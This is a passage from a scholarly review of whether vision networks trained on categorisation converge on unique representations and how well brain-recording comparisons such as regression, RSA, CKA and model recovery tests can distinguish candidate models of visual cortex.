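where $x$ is the image, $\varphi$ is the nonlinearity, $g_j$ is the summed input of unit $j$ in the layer below, and $v_j$ contains that unit's outgoing weights. If two networks produce the same total, either their functions $g_j$ match or two different sets of functions happen to add up to the same result. A layer is minimal, roughly, if its units' functions are separate enough to tell apart from the total. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, in minimal layers, such coincidences are either impossible or limited to a set of weights with zero volume. The functions $g_j$ must otherwise match, and they are the summed inputs of the layer below, so the same step applies again one layer down.

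This result is much stronger than that of the linear analysis of output probabilities, which left at least 503 of 512 penultimate directions undetermined when there were ten categories. Ten logits can be enough here because each unit adds its own kink to them. The networks can differ in width or depth, as long as their layers can be matched.

Yamins and Nayebi call this process zippering, after a pattern in Thobani and colleagues' retrained AlexNets. Linear agreement between the networks fell at each nonlinearity and recovered before the next. Yamins and Nayebi infer that the units are used, and that each nonlinearity mixes in seed-specific information that the next layer's weights then discard.

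The same pattern shows that the matching was incomplete. ReLU preserves positive scaling, so units that matched up to a positive scale factor would still agree after the nonlinearity. If nearly all units had matched this way, agreement would have dropped very little. And if the layers contain seed-specific information that the next layer discards, these networks carry more information than the task needs. The pattern therefore supports the idea that later weights make the networks agree again, but it counts against the claim that such networks are minimal.

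The theory may explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared single-unit tuning in vision transformers. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi show that the residual stream has no preferred units, but that the attention and nonlinear branches inside the blocks have components that must match. They predict that researchers will find shared tuning in those branches.

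### What equal accuracy does not supply

Zippering requires linear agreement at the start, which equal accuracy does not guarantee, as the cubed logits example showed. Exactly equal probabilities would be enough, because the two networks' logits for any input could then differ only by a constant added to all of them, and subtracting the average logit removes that constant. The formal proofs also require the agreement to hold over a continuous region of activity, not just on a finite set of photographs.

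Separately trained networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of their results that allow for error. In the zippering result, the error in one layer is at most $L$ times the error in the next, where $L$ depends on the networks. These factors multiply across layers, so if $L$ is 2 throughout, a mismatch at the last layer could be 32 times as large five layers earlier. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for standard architectures, so nobody can yet say how many units must match when, say, linear predictivity at the last layer is 80 per cent.

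The approximate theorem for adjacent layers shows that units come to match as the linear mismatch shrinks to zero, if the weights stay within fixed limits, but it doesn't show that training shrinks the mismatch. In the experiments with retrained networks, agreement levelled off while accuracy was still improving.

### Spare units and exceptional weights

Of the theorem's premises, minimality most directly excludes the earlier counterexamples. Theiss and colleagues changed a layer's geometry by adding units that the next layer ignored. The guarantee does not cover these unused units, though they still count towards the layer's width $d$. If the next layer ignores 360 of 400 units, the theorem applies to the other 40.

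Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network with far more parameters than it needs can still use most of the units in each layer. The right comparison is between $m$ and the layer's width, which is usually modest. One common vision transformer represents each image patch with 768 numbers, which is not obviously too many to represent the visual world. They add that larger language models, trained with more data and computation, keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. They conclude that $m/d$ is often "not tiny" and may be moderate or high.

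It is fair to separate width from parameter count, but the evidence from scaling is indirect because larger models usually gain depth as well as width. A lower loss therefore does not show that any particular layer needed its extra units. The argument is also weaker for categorisation than for predicting text. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 penultimate units for ten categories. In Hong and Ling's model of neural collapse with non-negative activations, each unit at the minimum responds to at most one category. The 512 units would then have at most ten different patterns of activity on the training images, and the remaining 502 or more would be silent or scaled copies. Real networks collapse less completely, but in this case training on categories pushes a layer away from minimality.

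The exceptional weights form a set of zero volume, like a line drawn on a dartboard, which a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting exactly. But trained weights are not random. A penalty on large weights pulls unneeded weights towards zero, and the set of networks in which a given weight is exactly zero also has zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect training to produce the exceptional weights in their theorem, and they leave the question to future work.

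Minimality does not always guarantee uniqueness either, as Grillo and Montúfar showed with ReLU networks that had no removable unit. Whether it does depends on the kind of machine. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, discusses a similar contrast for transducers, which are machines with hidden states that receive actions and produce observations. Ordinary transducers with the same behaviour need not share a unique minimal form, and allowing a small error does not change this. Minimal *linear* transducers with the same behaviour are unique up to an invertible linear map, and Cifuentes proves that this still holds approximately when their behaviour is only nearly the same.

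Yamins and Nayebi speculate that real brains are close to minimal because evolution selects against wasting energy. Cao and Yamins cite a small, apparently near-optimal circuit that controls navigation in the fruit fly. But neurons are noisy, and a brain could benefit from keeping several copies of a useful response, since averaging them reduces noise. Exact copies are a minor problem for the theorem about adjacent layers, which counts each distinct unit once, but a bigger one for comparisons based on distances.

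### Matched units with different distances

Two networks can have the same distinct units and still score poorly on representational similarity analysis (RSA), because duplicated units change the distances between stimuli. Regression can correct for this by reweighting the units.

Yamins and Nayebi show how to split a layer's table of similarities between stimuli into a core that depends on the task and a remainder produced by duplication, rescaling and similar changes. Their theorems apply to the core, but the remainder can be large enough to dominate the raw RSA score. They describe ways to remove the remainder before comparing networks.

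Recording from a brain can create a similar distortion. Neurons with similar tuning tend to lie close together in visual cortex, so an electrode array may sample some kinds of response many times and miss others. Electrode placement could then produce a low RSA score. Yamins and Nayebi say that distinguishing this effect from a real difference in redundancy is an open problem.

Yamins and Nayebi also predict that regression scores should match similarities in behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA scores do, among networks that do a hard task well. Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly, so the theory did not apply to them. Repeating the comparison with only accurate networks would test this reply. Until someone does, their suggestion that the choice of measure is "a bit moot" seems premature,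 especially since, under their own account, raw RSA scores can differ arbitrarily between networks with matching units.

### Is categorising objects hard in the required sense?

Cao and Yamins think that categorising objects in natural scenes is plausibly hard enough to leave only one solution. A visual system has to distinguish a huge variety of objects despite changes in viewpoint and distance. Researchers also tried many designs that failed before they found one that worked, and evolution and computer vision independently reached similar solutions.

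The failed designs show that solutions are hard to find, but they don't show that the solutions are alike. A thousand valid codes scattered among a trillion twelve-digit numbers would be very hard to guess, but they need not have any digits in common. The two paths were also not fully independent. Cao and Yamins note that the engineers may have used models inspired by people who had drawn on neuroscience decades earlier. They credit these networks' success as brain models to the task and the architecture together, so that success cannot show how much the task contributed.

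Yamins and Nayebi's $m$ is a more precise measure. They propose estimating it by narrowing a layer, removing units from it, or retraining with a restricted width. If a layer has 400 units, a researcher could retrain the network with 300, 200 and 100 units there and see at which width it can no longer reach the original loss.

These experiments can show that $m$ is small much more easily than that it is large. If a network with 100 units reaches the target loss, $m$ is at most 100, but if training fails, a solution of that size may still exist. The value of $m$ also depends on the target loss, since a network that only has to be fairly accurate can have fewer units.

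In a deep network, the definition fixes the number of used units in one layer but lets all the other layers adjust. Suppose a network with fifty layers can reach the same loss when one layer's units are always switched on, which makes that layer linear. Then $m$ for that layer is zero, even if the whole network needs thousands of nonlinear units. The same could be true of every layer taken separately. A task could therefore be very demanding for the whole network while the guarantee for each layer stayed low.

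No published measurement of $m$ settles the question for object categorisation, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues' networks were less alike when trained on a hundred categories than on ten, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, in which harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike across seeds but their weights less alike. This result fits the theory well, but the tasks were not object categorisation.

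The variety of tasks may matter more than the difficulty of any one of them. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks learned geometric tasks about 5,075 cities whose coordinates stayed the same throughout. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities in distinctly different ways, but networks trained on several tasks developed similar arrangements, even when they had no tasks in common. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) concludes from theory that representations converge when the tasks together cover all the dimensions of the underlying data. Categorising objects does not obviously meet this condition, because an object's category gives little information about its position or orientation.

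### Convergence across different tasks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained only on images and others only on text. One of their explanations is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which they credit to the contravariance principle.

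Contravariance implies that minimal solutions to the same hard task will agree very closely, whereas the Platonic hypothesis implies some agreement between solutions to different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi note that the Platonic hypothesis predicts a much lower level of agreement.

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models. For each image, they found the nearest neighbours in each of two models (the other images with the most similar representations) and calculated what share the models had in common. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than weaker models did. In a separate test with captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models.

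In one of their results, CLIP, a family of vision models trained to match images with captions, had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did, but the similarity fell after further training on ImageNet categories. This suggests that categorisation can move a representation away from the one that other tasks produce. It is weak evidence about training on categories from scratch, because training on captions had already made CLIP unusually similar to language models.

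Several studies in 2026 re-examined how much of the convergence was real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives two reasons why larger models can score higher by chance. Using few stimuli inflates CKA more in wide layers, and deep models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for both, the paper shuffles which caption goes with which image, recalculates the best score many times, and treats scores that shuffling can produce as zero.

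In 204 pairs of vision and language models, this calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, which it calls the Aristotelian hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper also compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Better models agreed more about which links belonged to the tree, but this trend flattened as the comparison required closer agreement about the links' lengths. The same happened with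 neighbours. The paper concludes that the pattern of relations converges both locally and globally, and that distances converge much less.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both conclusions. Every minimum spanning tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats a local one. They also show that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level rises with the effective dimension of the representations. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. Agreement between neighbours has held up well under calibration,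 but the evidence for shared global geometry is much weaker and still disputed.

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many items the test includes. The ten photographs nearest to a picture of a cat might be other cats in a varied set of a thousand, but all tabby cats on sofas in a set of a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of a reported collapse in overlap on larger test sets to this change of scale.

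Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain how networks could agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their statistical model, every network represents an item as a sum of its attributes, such as "cat", "sofa" and "indoors", but the strengths of the attributes differ between networks. Items that share many attributes are close together in every good network, while the exact distances depend on the strengths. The strengths depend partly on the training objective, so networks with the same objective should agree more.

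Shared architecture also accounts for some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 among untrained language models and 0.612 among trained ones. The size of that difference is uncertain because CKA can be high by chance in wide layers, but two trained networks can clearly be very similar for reasons other than what they learned.

### Neighbours in a network that knows only categories

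For networks trained only on categories, neighbour overlap has the same weakness as CKA on varied photographs, because the labels alone can raise it above chance. Suppose two networks sort 1,000 test images perfectly into ten categories of 100, with a tight cluster for each category, but arrange the images at random within each cluster. Each image's ten nearest neighbours are then a random ten of the 99 others in its category, so the two networks share about 10 per cent of them on average. The overlap expected by chance, found by shuffling all 1,000 images, is only about 1 per cent, even though the two representations have nothing in common except the categories.

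Comparing only images from one category removes this effect, and the overlap between these two networks would then be no higher than chance. This comparison is also a more relevant test for models of inferior temporal cortex, because those models have to match differences within categories.

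## Whether brain recordings can single out one representation

If training on categories leaves several representations possible, neuroscientists might still choose among them by scoring how well each one matches brain recordings. This works only if the scores differ clearly and the right representation scores highest. So far, comparisons with recordings from the later visual areas have distinguished trained networks from untrained ones far better than from each other.

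### Nine architectures that scored alike

In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 varied model representations with IT, and a deep network trained on category labels matched IT best. A few years later there were many such networks, and telling them apart was harder. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These ranged from 1.24 million to 138 million parameters and from 8 to 201 layers.

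The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places in a scanner. Storrs and colleagues first computed RDMs from each layer without fitting. They then fitted the layers to the brain data by reducing each layer to its 100 main directions of variation and adjusting how much each direction counted towards the distances in the RDM. In a second step, they weighted the layers relative to each other. They always tested the result on people and images not used for fitting.

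Without fitting, every layer of every network fell short of the noise ceiling, the score a perfect model would be expected to reach given how much people differ from one another. On average, training on categories increased the share of explainable variance that the networks explained by 57 per cent, and fitting increased it by 124 per cent. After both training and fitting, all nine architectures performed equally well, and depth made no difference.

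Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet produces features that matter in human IT, but not in the proportions found there. The match to IT also dropped sharply towards the output layers of most networks. They attribute this drop to training on labels, which makes the last layers discard degrees of similarity between images, much as neural collapse would.

### Networks trained on position, distance or rotation

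The nine networks were all trained on the same task, so their equal scores provide little evidence about whether categorisation is the right one. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, varied the task and kept the images fixed. They used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million pictures, each showing one object in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained some copies of a ResNet-50 to name the object's category and others to estimate only its distance from the camera, its position in the picture, or its rotation.

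The scores below come from linear regression onto macaque recordings and are averaged over five seeds. They range from 0 to 1. The last column also includes the early visual areas V1 and V2.

| Training target | V4 | IT | Mean of four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.387 | 0.246 | 0.238 |
| Distance | 0.577 | 0.472 | 0.399 |
| Position in the picture | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.405 |
| Rotation | 0.568 | 0.460 | 0.403 |
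| Category (117) | 0.582 | 0.501 | 0.412 |
| Individual object (548) | 0.588 | 0.509 | 0.412 |
| ImageNet category (1,000 categories, photographs) | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.430 |

A network that learned only one number per image, the distance, reached 97 per cent of the mean score of a network that learned 117 categories. The two are practically tied in V4, and the category-trained network scores slightly higher in IT, by 0.029. Switching from rendered pictures to ImageNet adds 0.056, although that changes the number of categories as well as the images.

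The scores might be close because the networks are alike, or because the regression can't detect their differences. Xie and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation. Measured by linear CKA, networks trained on different tasks had very similar early and middle layers, often as similar as those of copies of one network trained from different seeds. They diverged only in the last few layers. The layers that best predicted the recordings mostly came before that point, so the comparison with the brain relied on the layers where the task made the least difference.

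The shared images may explain part of the similarity. When Xie and colleagues trained networks to categorise objects, the middle layers carried more information about position if the objects' positions varied than if the objects were always centred, even though the networks had no position labels. This information declined again in the last two layers.

The near tie did not hold on every test. On five further sets of IT recordings, which are not public, spatially trained networks did significantly worse than category-trained ones on two sets and better on one. They also matched primates' behaviour much less well (0.107 for networks trained on distance, against 0.440 for those trained on categories), but the behavioural test consisted of categorisation tasks, so it favoured networks trained to categorise.

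### Eight categories or a thousand

"Categorisation" also covers many tasks. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs with between 2 and 64 broad categories. They defined the categories by finding the directions along which an already trained network's responses varied most, then splitting the photographs at the median along each direction. Three splits give eight categories, so a label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for the usual thousand categories.

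Researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight categories fit the data at least as well as the same architecture trained on 1,000. Yet their representations differed from that of the 1,000-category network, and were not just simplified versions of it, because keeping only its main directions did not reproduce their scores.

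Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with hand-made categories and with broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. This addresses the objection that their original broad categories carried over knowledge from the network that produced them, which had already learned fine categories. The WordNet result is also some evidence against the view that harder tasks yield better brain models, because naming the broad category is no harder than naming the fine one by Cao and Yamins' definition.

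The choice of categories did matter. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on categories derived from raw pixels, which reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. These networks matched the higher areas less well than an untrained network did.

### Trained and untrained networks in early and late areas

Training makes a large difference in the higher visual areas. In Xie and colleagues' IT data, every trained network scored nearly twice as high as the untrained one, or higher. But Mehta and Bonner found that trained and untrained networks scored about the same in the human early visual areas, and that the untrained network matched macaque V1 best.

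Leutenegger made a stronger claim of this kind in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, which reported that untrained networks matched V1 better than trained ones. The advantage was consistent across seeds but not across analyses. In November 2026, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traced the advantage to a step in preparing the data.

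Each voxel has its own average response, and these averages form a profile that is present in the response to every image. If the profile stays in the data, the correlation between the responses to two images depends heavily on how strongly each image drives the whole area, which in V1 follows the image's contrast. The V1 RDM then mostly reflects contrast, and so does the RDM of an untrained network. Removing the profile cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people, the lead appeared only when Leutenegger left the profile in.

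With regression instead of RSA, the trained network scored higher in both datasets, including for all eight people in the second. But neither network did well, and a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. Mehta and Bonner's RSA also used correlation distance, so their V1 result could depend on that choice of distance too.

For the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects, the evidence is more stable. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that trained networks scored higher than untrained ones there in all five seeds, by 0.012 with small images and 0.011 with large ones. They also scored higher in IT in all five seeds, by 0.012 and 0.006. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation* estimated the uncertainty by resampling the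 images, and for large images the IT difference was then compatible with zero. Repeating the training shows only that the result doesn't depend on the seed, and a different set of images could still reverse it.

### Six hundred models on a plateau

Better networks and more recordings might distinguish between the candidate representations. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) evaluated over 600 vision models on eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and three kinds of human brain measurement. They fitted a linear regression from one layer of each model to each brain area.

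Scores rose with the amount of training data and computation, then levelled off in every dataset. Architecture mattered a lot for models trained on few images, but with more training, different architectures levelled off at similar scores. Models trained without category labels, or on images with captions, also reached about the same level.

More brain data for fitting the regression raised the scores most. A more flexible mapping could also raise them. On one set of macaque recordings, replacing the linear regression with a small attention network raised the average score from 0.801 to 0.846. A model's score thus depends considerably on the mapping, so the same model can look more or less like the brain without any change to its representation.

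Gokce and colleagues also continued training a vision transformer on ImageNet and brain responses together. If recordings can single out a representation, training on them should move the network towards it. The average score across datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The gains were small but probably real, since they mostly carried over to other datasets.

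Gokce and colleagues suggest that large-scale training pushes models towards similar representations. But the plateau in how well models predict brain recordings would look much the same if the models still differed in ways that the regression doesn't capture. Gokce and colleagues also caution that better prediction does not by itself show that a model works as the brain does.

### Model recovery

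One way to decide between these explanations is a model recovery test, which tries the method on a case where the answer is known. Researchers use one of the candidate models to generate the data that would normally come from a brain, then run the usual comparison on all the candidates. If the method is sound, the model that generated the data should score highest. The recovery rate is the share of tests in which it does.

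Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with six quite different architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections (loops that feed a layer's output back into it). In place of brain recordings, they used one network's responses to 3,200 images of objects. The matching candidate was usually a copy of that network trained from a different random seed. They recorded 3,000 units per layer, far more than electrode studies usually record, and added no noise.

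Even so, linear regression identified the wrong architecture for several layers of three of the networks. Some layers of ResNet-18, which has no recurrent connections, scored as most similar to CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist with those recordings would have wrongly concluded that the system was recurrent. CKA ranked the right architecture first for all the networks tested, though some wrong architectures scored almost as high.

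Han and colleagues give no overall recovery rate. They also ran a test in which the source network's exact architecture was missing from the candidates, which is more realistic because no candidate is ever an exact copy of the brain. They tried only to tell whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer, using 12 convolutional candidates and 14 transformers. Across three source networks, the two families did not differ significantly in 15 layers with CKA and in 10 with regression.

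Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different seed, or slightly better. So a model with the right architecture and training might score no higher than AlexNet does, because its seed is different. They suspect that there may be little more to learn from regression scores.

### Recovery with realistic noise

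Those tests left out noise. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) included it, using human judgements instead of brain recordings. They simulated an experiment in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A model can do the same by finding the two pictures it represents most similarly and choosing the third. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear map to each of 20 vision models so that its choices matched 4.5 million human ones as closely as possible. They then made the simulated choices as variable as people's, so that even a perfect model would predict only about 68 per cent of them.

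Each of the 20 models in turn generated simulated choices, and all 20 were then refitted to those choices. Guessing would identify the model that generated them 5 per cent of the time.

| Simulated choices used for fitting | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | below 20% |
| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | below 80% |

The curve had flattened by the end, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much. Adding ten more candidates lowered the rate to about 70 per cent. Even the broader question of whether the source had learned from labels, from captions or without supervision was answered correctly only 73.7 per cent of the time.

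The mistakes were also systematic, with one model, a version of CLIP, often ranking first when another had generated the data. Four of the 20 models ranked below second, on average, on data they had generated themselves. A model may therefore rank first on real brain recordings partly because it can easily be fitted to any data.

Avitan and Golan stress that these rates apply to one behavioural task and one set of models, and that nobody can infer from them how severe the problem is for brain recordings. A recording gives many graded responses to each image, whereas a judgement gives one choice out of three. The problem could be milder with recordings, or worse if the recordings are noisy.

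### How differences disappear

**Flexible fitting.** Reweighting a network's features to fit brain recordings can hide how common each feature is, just as it can undo a stretched axis. In an example from Storrs and colleagues, two networks have the same filters for oriented edges, but one devotes most of its units to a single orientation. After reweighting, both predict brain responses equally well. This is harmless if the aim is only to learn which features the brain has.

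The number of adjustable weights does not seem to be the main problem. Avitan and Golan's linear map has about 4.2 million weights for a layer of 2,048 units, but recovery did not improve when they reduced every model to 500 dimensions, which left 250,000 weights. Recovery was more likely to fail the more fitting had changed a model's geometry. Models that began far from human judgements changed a great deal, and after fitting, a different model often predicted their choices better than the model that had produced them.

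Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify which model had generated the data, but all the models then predicted human data less accurately. Researchers who choose a fitting method only by how well it predicts will therefore tend to choose the one that is worst at telling models apart.

**Few or unsuitable stimuli.** Storrs and colleagues used 12 images in each round of testing, which give 66 pairwise distances. Even if those distances were independent, a correlation of 0.4 would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, enough to hide most differences between good models. They are not independent, because each image contributes to 11 of them. Averaging over many rounds helps, but every round draws on the same 62 images.

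The kind of image also matters. Han and colleagues could identify the source better with natural photographs and rendered objects than with 135 images of textures and noise, even for early layers. Such texture and noise images are a standard test for models of V1 and V2.

Noise in the recordings shrinks the differences between models' scores. In Storrs and colleagues' data, even a perfect model would have reached a correlation of only about 0.4, the noise ceiling. Two models that reached 80 and 70 per cent of that ceiling would score 0.32 and 0.28, a difference of 0.04. Dividing the scores by the ceiling restores the difference to 0.10 but enlarges the uncertainty by the same factor. In the data from inferior temporal (IT) cortex in "Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation", the lower estimate of the ceiling was 0.021 and all the networks scored between 0.004 and 0.009, so they can hardly be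 ranked.

### Stimuli that make models disagree

Randomly chosen images are inefficient for telling models apart because good models make mostly similar predictions about them. Two faces that differ in shape usually differ in colouring too, so a model that relies on shape and one that relies on colouring will both predict that the faces are dissimilar. A single pair with the same shape but different colouring would distinguish the two models. Researchers call such stimuli controversial and can search for them automatically.

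*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with six networks of the same architecture. Two were trained to identify faces, one from photographs and one from computer-generated faces. Two more were trained to reconstruct such images. A fifth was trained on inverse rendering, working out the 3D shape, texture, pose and lighting that produced a picture. The sixth was trained only to categorise ImageNet's objects.

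To find controversial pairs, a program adjusts a set of generated faces step by step. At each step it treats one network as the source and calculates

$$u = -e^{-10\,(r_{\text{own}}-r_{\text{rival}})}.$$

$r_{\text{own}}$ measures how well a second copy of the source, trained from another seed, predicts the source's judgements of dissimilarity. $r_{\text{rival}}$ measures how well the best other model predicts them. The program averages $u$ over all sources and layers and changes the faces to increase that average. If $r_{\text{own}}$ is 0.9 and $r_{\text{rival}}$ is 0.95, $u$ is −1.65. If $r_{\text{rival}}$ is only 0.4, $u$ is −0.007, which leaves little to gain, so the search concentrates on models that are still easy to confuse.

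The second copy of each network is important because Kapoor and colleagues found that retrained networks agree less on unfamiliar images. With only one copy of each, the search might find faces on which the networks differ because of their random seeds rather than the tasks they were trained on.

In simulated recovery tests, controversial faces identified the network that had generated the data more often than random faces did. Guo and colleagues then asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how dissimilar they looked. They compared these rankings with the distances between faces in each network, without fitting any weights to the judgements. With random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they matched the rankings. With controversial faces of the same type, the two networks that had learned to identify or reconstruct computer-generated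 faces matched the rankings less well than the other four.

Which network matched the recordings best still depended on the type of face. The inverse-rendering network was among the best on computer-generated faces, while the network trained to identify people from photographs did best on realistic ones. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the conditions, these two tied for first with the network trained on object categories. Recordings can therefore fail to separate networks trained on tasks as different as naming objects and recovering the 3D causes of a face. All six networks also fell well short of the noise ceiling.

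The method could in principle be used with brain recordings, but it would need images that separate the networks in the relevant area and enough repetitions to overcome the noise. It can only separate the candidates included in the search, so faces chosen to distinguish six networks may not help distinguish a seventh.

### How much ambiguity is left

In Xie and colleagues' scores for IT, the worst network trained on a single rendered-image task scores 0.214 above the untrained network, while the range among these single-task networks is 0.049. In V4, the figures are 0.181 and 0.020. By this rough measure, the gap between training and no training is about four times the range across tasks in IT and nine times the range in V4.

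Brain recordings have removed much of the ambiguity, but mostly by ruling out networks that are poor models of the higher areas, such as untrained networks and those trained on categories based on pixel statistics. Among networks that have learned something useful from varied images, the evidence does not yet single out an architecture, a number of categories, or even categorisation as the training task.

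More data would not remove all of the remaining ambiguity, because even a perfect regression score does not determine the distances between stimuli. Better-chosen images and less flexible fitting might remove the rest. Avitan and Golan call for recovery tests with noise that matches each kind of brain recording, which would show how large a lead must be to be meaningful. Without such a test, a lead of two or three hundredths is weak evidence that the leading network has the right representation.

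## Which claims about the brain survive non-uniqueness

Neuroscientists use networks trained on categories to support at least four different claims:

- The network predicts neural responses.
- The features it has learned are the brain's features.
- Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is as it is because it serves categorisation.
- The network's layers correspond to cortical areas.

The claim about prediction holds no matter how many other representations would categorise equally well. The other claims all require something to be unique, though not always the representation that training on categorisation produces.

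### Predicting responses

If a regression from a network's units to a brain area's responses succeeds on new images, the network predicts those responses, whether or not other networks would too. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that accurate predictions are useful for brain–computer interfaces and for designing stimuli that drive particular neurons strongly. For those purposes, it doesn't matter whether a network with very different hidden layers would make the same predictions.

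Uniqueness starts to matter when a claim is about category-trained networks in general rather than one network, because copies trained from other seeds may respond differently. The choice of images and recordings also limits the claim. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, placing it in the top ten of a public ranking, but 0.245 on another set, placing it outside the top 110.

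### Sharing the brain's features

The argument that a layer shares IT's features usually starts from the fact that the layer predicts IT well. It rests on a second premise, that only a layer with IT's features could predict IT so well. That premise is a uniqueness claim, but it is about which features can produce a high score, not which features categorisation training produces.

Bowers and colleagues reject that step. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have entirely different mechanisms. They also describe an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to photographs, and the location of the patch indicated the category. Networks trained on these photographs learned to use the patch. When the distances between the patch locations mirrored the distances between categories in macaque IT, the networks' RSA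 scores against IT came close to those of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Other arrangements of the patches lowered the scores.

The researchers had to choose the patch locations to get this result, so it shows that a high score can mislead, but not how often. Ordinary photographs contain a similar confound, because an object's shape and texture usually go together. When a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, many networks label it an elephant, whereas people call it a cat. A layer that relies on texture could still predict neurons that respond to shape if the test images never separate the two.

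In a reply, Schrimpf and co-authors object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models and avoid public benchmarks. The objection is reasonable if the question is which model is currently best, but that model may still rely on different features from people. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that networks use different strategies from people and report that the mismatch is growing as networks become more accurate. They think better training data and learning algorithms can fix it.

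Even if categorisation training does not determine a unique representation, a good regression score still shows that some weighted sum of the layer's units varies across the test images much as the neurons do. This is enough to reject many simpler models. To show that the network and the neurons use the same feature, researchers need images that vary the feature while keeping everything correlated with it fixed.

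### Similarity at a chosen level of abstraction

In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins argue that critics often ask for the wrong kind of sameness between model and brain. They start from Kaplan and Craver's requirement that an explanatory model's variables should correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between those parts. Cao and Yamins add two conditions. The model must be "runnable", meaning it can produce the behaviour from new inputs of the kind the animal receives. The mapping from model to brain must also be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal's brain to another's.

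These conditions exclude some models that predict very well. Cao and Yamins give the example of a seven-layer network that accurately reproduces how a single cortical neuron turns inputs into outputs. They do not count it as a mechanistic model because its layers do not correspond to parts of the cell. They would also exclude a huge network with one hidden layer that categorised as well as a deep one, because its single layer could not be mapped onto a series of brain areas in the way one monkey's areas map onto another's.

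On their view, some non-uniqueness is harmless. Two macaques do not have matching sets of IT neurons. If a linear map relates one animal's IT to another's, then two networks that differ only by an invertible linear map are equally good models of IT. But no linear map can account for the nonlinear changes that Dong and colleagues describe, or for most changes in the null space of the readout, so this argument does not show that those differences are harmless.

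Cao and Yamins treat the linear map as provisional. When they wrote, no experiment had recorded enough neurons under comparable conditions to show whether two animals' IT responses are linearly equivalent. They also note that a linear map can change the proportion of neurons that prefer faces, so it is too loose in at least one respect. The claim about shared features is therefore only that they are the same up to the differences between individual animals, which neuroscientists still have to measure.

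### Explaining IT by its purpose

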